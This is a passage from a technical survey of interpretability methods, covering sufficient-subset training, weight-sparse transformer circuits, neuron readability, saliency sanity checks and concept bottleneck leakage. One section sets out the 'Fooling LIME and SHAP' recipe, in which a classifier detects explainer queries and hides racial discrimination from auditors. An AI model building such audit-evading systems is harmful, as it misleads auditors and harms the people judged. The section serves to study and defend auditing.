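| SST, mask token | 28.96 | 98.05 | 75.7 | 39 | 95.88 | 44.81 |
| SST, random words | 49.7 | 77.7 | 95.67 | 53.69 | 93.12 | 95.35 |

In a 250-word review, Anchors would mark about three words, and the two SST models would mark 72 and 124. When the unmarked words are replaced with the mask token, SST's explanations are sufficient 98% of the time, compared with 40% for Anchors. When they are replaced with random words, SST's lead is less than seven percentage points, a small gain for explanations 44 times as long. Anchors reached its ten-minute limit on a fifth of the reviews.

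SIS deserves more attention than Anchors because, on IMDB with the mask token, it is almost exactly as good as SST, marks fewer words and needs no retraining, although it takes 15 seconds per review. SST's advantage over SIS is much clearer on SNLI. SST lowered accuracy by less than one point on both tasks.

### Different models and an arbitrary half

In all these comparisons, Anchors, SIS and gradient search explained networks with ordinary training, while SST explained networks trained on partly masked inputs, which may make them easier to explain by any method. The results support the claim that developers who can retrain a network can get fast explanations that are often sufficient. They don't show that SST explains a given network better than Anchors would, and SST can't explain an existing network without changing it. Running Anchors and SIS on the SST-trained networks would separate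 the effect of the training from the effect of the marking.

Another problem appears when the size penalty is very weak. On MNIST with the zero baseline, the share of pixels marked approached 50% as $\lambda$ approached zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the 0.5 threshold. About half of the marks happen to be above it before training, and with almost no penalty they hardly change. The network then learns to predict well from an arbitrary half of the pixels.

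This suggests that the second loss term has little effect on which inputs the model marks. A hard threshold has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, so unless training uses a smoother substitute, that term can train the network to predict from the marked inputs but can't directly improve the choice of inputs. A sufficient set would then be one the network has adapted to, which may not contain the best evidence.

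It also casts doubt on the explanations that are about half the input long (50.8% and 50.75% on CIFAR-10, 49.7% on IMDB and 53.69% on SNLI). These lengths may partly reflect the starting point rather than what the task needs. Dai and Goebel's model classified IMDB reviews with 10% of the tokens and lost only 0.2 points, though it didn't have to withstand random words. The objection applies less to the very short explanations, because the penalty clearly moved their lengths far from half. On CIFAR-10 with random changes, nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 gave lengths between 2.6% and 12.6%.

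### Event logs and language models

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the method to networks that predict the next step in a helpdesk ticket, an IT incident or a loan application. Between 41% and 67% of the explanations were sufficient, depending on the dataset. With only very weak size penalties, the range rose to 61–81%. They note that weaker penalties produce fewer empty explanations, so the problem of empty explanations arises in practice as well as in theory.

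Anchors gave a sufficient explanation in 2% to 16% of cases, but on two of the four datasets this was largely because it usually ran out of time. On the incident data it finished 4% of cases, and 52% of those explanations were sufficient, slightly more than the 48% for the trained network at the usual penalties. The trained network's explanations averaged 6 to 125 values, and few people could take in 125 at once.

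*TEFM* (2026) combines sufficiency and an L1 penalty in a similar way for language models that make predictions from structured data. Gradients can't pass through the language model at this stage, so the method trains a small network to imitate its predictions and fits the mask to that network. This makes the explanation post-hoc again. Inputs that are sufficient for the small network may not be sufficient for the language model, so they need a separate test on the language model.

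## Training experiments with networks whose weights are mostly zero

Marked inputs show what went into a prediction, and a sparse final layer shows the last step of the calculation, but neither shows the steps in between. For example, the feature extractor before Wong and colleagues' sparse ImageNet layer keeps all of its more than 20 million weights, so a reader who learns that a feature counts towards "ostrich" can't trace how the network computed that feature.

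Forcing nearly all the weights throughout the network to zero might make the earlier steps readable too. In an ordinary (dense) network, each unit connects to every unit it could use, so training can spread one concept thinly over many units. With only a few connections per unit, training has less room to do this, and a person can follow each connection back to its source. The main experiments with such networks test small language models on simple choices between two continuations of a text. They don't cover standard image or text classifiers, so applying the results to those classifiers is partly guesswork.

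### A hard limit instead of a penalty

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks with mostly zero weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). Their models are transformers, the usual architecture for language models, trained on Python code. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Each layer in turn reads from the channels and adds its results to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers consist of neurons that process one token at a time.

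After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, rather than adding a penalty on the weights. The model starts out dense, and the share of weights kept usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token is deliberately left dense. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens usually follow each other.

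Gao and colleagues also tried an L0 penalty with the hard-concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues. On a toy language task, this method gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, and a strong penalty often switched off all the model's weights and stopped learning.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model is too big to read whole, so the researchers looked for its circuits, the parts that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two next tokens. In one, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string and continue with `.add` or `+=` accordingly.

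A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A single neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. The explanation length is the number of edges, which Gao and colleagues average over tasks with the geometric mean. (Circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges average 100 on this measure.) They find the circuit for a task as follows:

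1. Give every node an on-off switch.
2. Run the model with each switched-off node frozen at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to minimise the task error plus a constant times the number of nodes that are on.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a target error, normally a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

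Step 3 uses a sparsity penalty, but it acts after training and shortens the explanation without changing the model. The circuit reaches the target with everything else frozen, which shows that it is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers freeze only the circuit, and performance on the task drops sharply.

### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted the next token about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

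Part of this gap may come from how edges are counted. The pruning removes nodes, not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. If 20 channels and 10 neurons survive in a dense model, there are 200 edges from the channels to the neurons, even if most of them hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those weights are zero and so aren't counted.

In a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, on three tasks with English sentences. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found that pruning could solve a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with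 about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. A small circuit may therefore result partly from the search that found it, which raises a question about faithfulness for the next section.

If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduces both circuit size and loss, because training can distribute those weights over more possible connections, leaving fewer per neuron. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

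The larger drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think sparse models of this type will probably never be as efficient as dense ones or match the best models. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss leaves out this difference, since a developer with the same computing power could have trained a much better dense model.

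### How one circuit closes a string

One of the published circuits has 12 nodes and nine edges. It closes a string that begins with `("` or `('` by predicting the matching quotation mark.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both opening tokens, so it detects quotation marks. Another is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so it distinguishes the two types. A single attention head, much later in the network, completes the task. It computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current token, and it gives more weight to values whose keys better match the query. The first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant, so the head picks out the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive result there favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

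The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes in the circuit have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others have a clear meaning only within the task.

A second circuit is better evidence of understanding, because it predicted the model's mistakes. The model has to end a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. In simplified numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. But two among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The full, unpruned model made this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the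 list contained unmatched ones. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so the sparse circuit revealed a weakness in models that were not trained to be readable.

Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. They doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Bridges to a dense model

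Most developers already have a dense model and want to understand that one. For this case, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model next to the dense one and connect the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training minimises the sparse model's ordinary prediction error plus three further terms:

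- the error of the conversions themselves;
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model and crosses into the sparse one;
- the same difference when a run starts in the sparse model and crosses into the dense one.

Each of the eight layers has a dense and a sparse version, which gives 256 possible combinations. The loss covers only runs that switch once between dense and sparse layers.

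In one test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's channel for the quotation mark's type from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

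By the definitions used here, a bridged model is a post-hoc explanation, because the dense model makes the predictions and a separate model describes it. Rudin worries that an explanation can match the predictions for the wrong reasons. This is less of a concern than usual for bridged models, because the two models have to agree at every layer, not just in their output. But they could still compute similar activations in different ways between two bridges, and a test that changes one channel checks only that channel.

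### Describing single weights

Circuits explain a model one task at a time, and the same weight can belong to many circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the token is a three-digit number".

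Two checks decide whether a rule is good. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the model's normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss when the weight is active only where rule $f$ holds. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}.$$

The inverse check uses the same formula, but with the weight active only where the rule does *not* hold. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule holds for no more than half of all tokens. The last condition is needed because a rule that always holds would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything.

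The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that have a passing rule. The strict test averages results over ten new stretches of text and also requires the average to be distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model (simple stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
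| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The first and last rows also differ in their data, and rules for Python may be easier to write. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, roughly a quarter pass in the sparse models.

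Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights fail the test. A passing rule also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. These models have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so a complete set of rules would be a long list of separate entries rather than a short explanation.

### Sparse factors for a trained network

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They replace a weight matrix $W$ of a trained network with the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$:

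$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K,$$

where $h$ is a set of activations that the network produces on sample text, and $K$ is the number of nonzero entries allowed. The product creates a layer of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If 100 inputs affect 100 outputs in fixed proportions, for example, the original matrix needs 10,000 weights and a single intermediate unit needs 200. Finding the best factors is NP-hard, so the method improves $A$ and $B$ in turn and keeps the largest entries.

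The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods use to train their replacements. At the same fidelity to the original network, its circuits generally had fewer edges on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than the models Gao and colleagues trained. An exact factorisation into dense matrices didn't do as well, which suggests that the circuits are shorter because the connections are sparse. On the larger models, however, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in the smallest version of GPT-2, where they had to fine-tune the factors because the errors added up. The result is again a post-hoc explanation. Its circuits describe the replacement, so any difference from the original network remains unexplained.

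### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Gao and colleagues motivate sparse training partly by superposition, the hypothesis that a dense network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over many neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. One of the standard examples was the neuron described at the start, which responds to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that, in Cammarata's view, this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

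Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features, but the same size and data, 99–100% were. The InceptionV1 result is more direct evidence about image classifiers than any result from the sparse transformers.

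The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also relays two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

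Later work gives the claim firmer support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron has two seemingly unrelated triggers, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, though these mostly stood for related concepts.

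In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a larger Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

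If these findings hold up, developers don't need sparse training to get readable neurons, but they may still need sparse training or another method to get short explanations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if each model's loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many for anyone to read, even if each neuron is clear. The connections make explanations longer still, because a neuron in a dense model with 2,048 channels takes input from all of them.

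Explanations of narrower behaviors may be much shorter. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how an ordinary language model matches verbs to their subjects. That is more than the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit, but the tasks and the units counted differ. The main remaining argument for training a model to be sparse is that this reduces the number of parts and connections. Because it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, it makes sense to try selecting neurons or fitting sparse factors in an existing model first.

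## Tests of whether explanations reflect what the model computes

A short explanation can still be wrong about the model. One useful check is to remove something the explanation should depend on and see whether the result changes, as in Drori's nonsense task in the previous section. Researchers can randomise the trained weights, shuffle the labels or replace concept names with nonsense. If the result stays the same, it did not depend on what they removed. Both post-hoc methods and models considered interpretable by design have failed such checks.

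### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible, which is risky. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces pictures that look much like some popular saliency maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new map with the original. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. For example, if a method gives the same explanations for a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, it does not explain how scans and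 diagnoses are related.

| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the class score for each pixel | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | slope at the last convolutional layer | map changes |
| Gradient × input | slope times pixel value | signs change, picture looks similar |
| Integrated gradients | slopes summed along a path from a baseline | signs change, picture looks similar |
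| Guided backpropagation | gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | almost none |

Multiplying the slope by the input explains the results in the middle rows. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with the slope is zero whatever the weights are. The outline of the digit therefore appears even if the network has learned nothing about digits. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

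### Objections to the random-weights test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may explain the earlier result. A digit picture contains only the digit, so a sound method might highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They designed tasks in which the correct map should highlight only part of what the picture shows. In one, the network must recognise digits whose bottom half is missing. In another, each picture combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and untrained networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the espresso.

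Their evidence consists of example maps, so it relies on the visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues warn about. It suggests that guided backpropagation maps depend on the model for some tasks. But with an ordinary image classifier, the user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two more technical objections. One concerns SSIM, a common measure of how similar two maps are. For patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps, it contains the factor

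$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced nothing but noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

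The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But it does not explain the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

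Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the random-weights test. The two results are compatible because the prediction depends on the main object, so a map that outlines the object can pick out pixels that matter without containing much information about the particular network.

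The test still catches problems. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP, one of the proposed methods, gave nearly the same maps after its developers randomised the last three layers. They traced this to values that grow so large on the way back through the network that the final weights hardly matter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a network designed to produce its own saliency maps, and the maps changed strongly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the outline of a digit disappears from the map when the network has learned random labels. But given Binder and colleagues' point about noise, designing a method to pass the test doesn't guarantee that its maps are informative.

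A similar control is useful for the sparse autoencoders discussed in earlier sections. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for features from trained and randomised transformers. A random network still preserves information about its input words, so some of its features probably respond to particular words and are easy to describe. The 95% accuracy of the neuron descriptions in the previous section would therefore be more informative alongside the accuracy of descriptions for an untrained network.

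### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

A method can also respond to the model and still give a misleading explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers to demonstrate this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Like LIME, SHAP explains a prediction by changing the input and rerunning the model. It divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features, and estimates each feature's share by replacing some features with typical background values.

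Both methods therefore query the model on artificial inputs. LIME adds random noise to every column of a table, which produces combinations that rarely occur in real records. A dishonest developer can exploit this:

1. Make artificial inputs in the same way as LIME or SHAP does.
2. Train a detector, here a random forest, to tell them from real records.
3. Deploy a classifier that discriminates on real records and behaves innocently on artificial ones.

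If $f$ is the discriminatory classifier and $\psi$ the innocent one, the deployed classifier is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the COMPAS data, $f$ labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The innocent classifier used an invented decoy feature unrelated to race. In one example, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the decoy's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42. The table shows how often the attack stopped the sensitive feature (race, or gender for the credit data) from ranking first. The last column shows how often the classifier designed to fool SHAP matched $f$'s predictions on real records.

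| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction as $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the deployed classifier agreed with the discriminatory classifier $f$ on every real test record. The attack on SHAP was less convincing because, on the crime data, the detector's mistakes caused a quarter of the deployed classifier's predictions to differ from those of $f$.

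These experiments show that an auditor can't use LIME to clear a model whose owner wants to hide something. They don't show that LIME misleads people about honestly trained models, though even without dishonesty, a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can dominate the explanation. The sparse explanation value has a similar weakness because it mixes the features of an applicant and a reference person, and a lender could in principle train a model to recognise such mixtures.

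In this case the auditor could more simply compare predictions for black and white defendants on real records, which would expose the classifier without any explanation. If the lender or court had to use a sparse linear model over the original columns, the auditor could also read off the weight on race. This advantage shrinks when a readable layer sits on an opaque extractor, because the extractor can hide the same trick. Researchers are still working on defences for the post-hoc methods, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

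### When explanation methods disagree

Slack and colleagues found that classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both can reveal a problem. But users need to know what to conclude when methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about the top features, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the features' numerical scores, because different methods use different scales.

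Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions. Researchers applied the measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement for tables, text and images. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

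Two explanations can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, and the input is $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, because its slope is 2 rather than 1. Gradient × input ranks $x_2$ first, because it contributes 3 rather than 0.2. Feature agreement is 0 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 2$, while rank agreement is 0 in both cases. Both rankings are correct because they order the features by different quantities. Sparse final layers have the same ambiguity, so one length measure, NEC, counts weights and the other, NCC, counts contributions.

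Agreement between explanation methods is just as inconclusive, because two methods can agree and still miss the same things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users a difficult choice between conflicting explanations.

### Random concept layers

In a concept bottleneck model, the scores and weights in the explanation produce the prediction, but a shortened list of them may not. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested this on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and counting how many predictions changed. In the label-free model, which was trained without a limit of five, 49% changed. In LaBo and LM4CV, two other concept models, 81% and 98% changed. In their own model, which was already trained to use about five concepts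 per class, 0.12% changed.

But even a complete list can mislead if the scores do not represent what their names suggest. Leakage is class information in the scores that goes beyond the concepts' names. Srivastava and colleagues prove how much of it is possible with a concept layer that no one has trained at all. Let the extractor produce $d$ features $z$, and compute $k$ "concept" scores as $Wz$, where $W$ is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution. For any linear class score $w\cdot z + b$, let $E(k)$ be the average squared error of the best imitation by a linear layer over the random scores. Then

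$$E(k) \le \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } k<d,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

With at least as many random scores as features, the final layer can recover all the features from the scores. Suppose the original class score is $3z_1 + z_2$, and the two random concepts are $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. Twice the first plus the second gives $3z_1 + z_2$. Someone could name these concepts "striped wing" and "red bill", and the model would be just as accurate. With fewer scores than features, $k$ random directions capture on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, which explains the factor $1 - k/d$.

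The theorem suggests that a short explanation should prevent most leakage. With 512 features and five random scores, the bound allows 99% of the error to remain. The experiments partly confirm this prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at an NEC of 5 and then averaged over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Dataset and extractor | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
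| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91 / 73.44 | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 / 40.13 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 / 61.97 | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 / 39.63 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 / 77.45 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the stricter limit lowers the random layer's accuracy by about 20 points. But a random layer still classifies 69% of the bird photographs correctly with five scores per species, 15 points more than the label-free model does with its named concepts.

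The limit doesn't remove leakage, for three reasons. First, the bound applies to five unselected random scores, whereas training can choose the best five of 512 for each species, from about 290 billion combinations. Second, each score is a continuous number that mixes all the features, so it carries far more information than a yes or no. Third, the ResNet-18 had already learned to separate these bird species. With CLIP, a general-purpose extractor, the random layer gets only 25%.

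### Random words as concepts

In the last table, VLG-CBM is the most accurate model in every row, and with the two ResNet extractors it loses less than one point of accuracy when its explanations get shorter. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows that this is a warning sign. It replaces all the concept names with random dictionary words, adding "bird" to give phrases such as "bird pizza", and then runs the usual labelling and training. The concept scores are trained, unlike those in a random layer, but on labels for meaningless phrases.

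VLG-CBM came close to the black box's accuracy with random words, at an NCC of only about 1.5. This is because its labelling step first assigns each concept to particular classes, then has an object detector look for the concept only in images of those classes. If "bird pizza" belongs to the cardinal, only cardinals can get a positive label for it, so learning to detect "bird pizza" is nearly the same as learning to detect cardinals. Srivastava and colleagues' random layer could not reveal this problem because it bypasses the labelling.

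Limiting the length doesn't help here either, because a sparsity penalty counts a hidden class detector as one concept, just like a genuine detector for red crests. A strict limit even favours class detectors, because one of them can replace several real concepts.

The researchers then had the detector check every concept on all images, as in the VLG-CBM variant from the earlier accuracy comparison. Accuracy fell for both real and random words, and real words did slightly better at low NCC. Their own model, M-CBM, clearly beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but was about equally accurate at 10 or more. Five of the six levels in the earlier CUB averages are 10 or higher, where accuracy is hardly evidence that the concept names mean anything. Even at low levels, random words do much better than chance, and the researchers conclude that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage.

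Concept names can beat random words overall even if some of them are wrong. GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human annotations on CUB in 69% of cases, or 74% when GPT-4.1 saw one image at a time. The human labels are also unreliable, because a single non-expert annotated each attribute. A concept can also be correct but useless. For one great grey shrike, the three largest contributions in the VLG-CBM variant were the absence of red shoulders, of a stocky body and of a "large black spider".

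### Concept precision and the Clarity score

A more direct test is concept precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the image. Panousis and Marcos compute it for each image, with a value of 0 if no concept is active, and average it over all images. If a model lists ten concepts for a bird and human annotators found four of them, precision is 0.4. The Clarity score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$, accuracy $A$ and sparsity $S$, where $S$ is the average share of concepts that are inactive:

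$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{A}}.$$

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any of its parts is low. With a sparsity of 0.838, a precision of 0.148 and an accuracy of 0.766, Clarity is 0.32, while the ordinary average would be 0.58.

The next table compares CUB models that all use CLIP ViT-B/16 but differ in how they score concepts and in which gate switches concepts off. For each gate, Panousis and Marcos chose the threshold that gave the highest Clarity. The number of active concepts follows from the sparsity and CUB's 312 attributes.

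| Concept scores | Gate | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to the name | hard-concrete | 76.6% | 51 | 0.148 | 0.32 |
| CLIP similarity to the name | random switch | 69.7% | 14 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| Trained on human labels | hard-concrete | 73.5% | 56 | 0.331 | 0.54 |
| Trained on human labels | sigmoid with L1 | 71.2% | 23 | 0.444 | 0.63 |
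| Trained on human labels | random switch | 69.6% | 12 | 0.527 | 0.69 |

The most accurate model has a precision of 0.148, so about 43 of the 51 concepts in a typical explanation are wrong. The last model is seven points less accurate, but about half of its 12 concepts are right. The second and last rows allow a cleaner comparison. Their accuracy is practically equal and their explanations have similar lengths, but precision is 0.196 in the second row and 0.527 in the last, a difference that accuracy and length alone would not reveal.

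Much of this difference comes from supervision. The last three models learned from the same kind of human labels used to calculate precision, while CLIP matched images to attribute names without such training and was barely better than chance. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos show have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of roughly 0.09. The effect of the gates is easier to see within the last three rows, where precision rises from 0.331 to 0.527 as accuracy falls by four points.

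Ordinary concept accuracy is also misleading because so few attributes are present. A model that marked every attribute as absent would be right about 90% of the time on those two birds. One CLIP model got 88.2% of concept decisions right but had a precision of 0.181, and the last model in the table got 90.1% right.

Precision does not count concepts that the model failed to list, and it requires human labels for every image. It also shows only that a concept is present, not how the model detected it. A classifier that recognises a species from its overall shape can infer the colour of the bill without looking at the bill. Panousis and Marcos note that earlier attribute classifiers often relied on such context. The Clarity score also includes accuracy, so a model can score higher without its explanations improving.

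### How a selector can pass on the label

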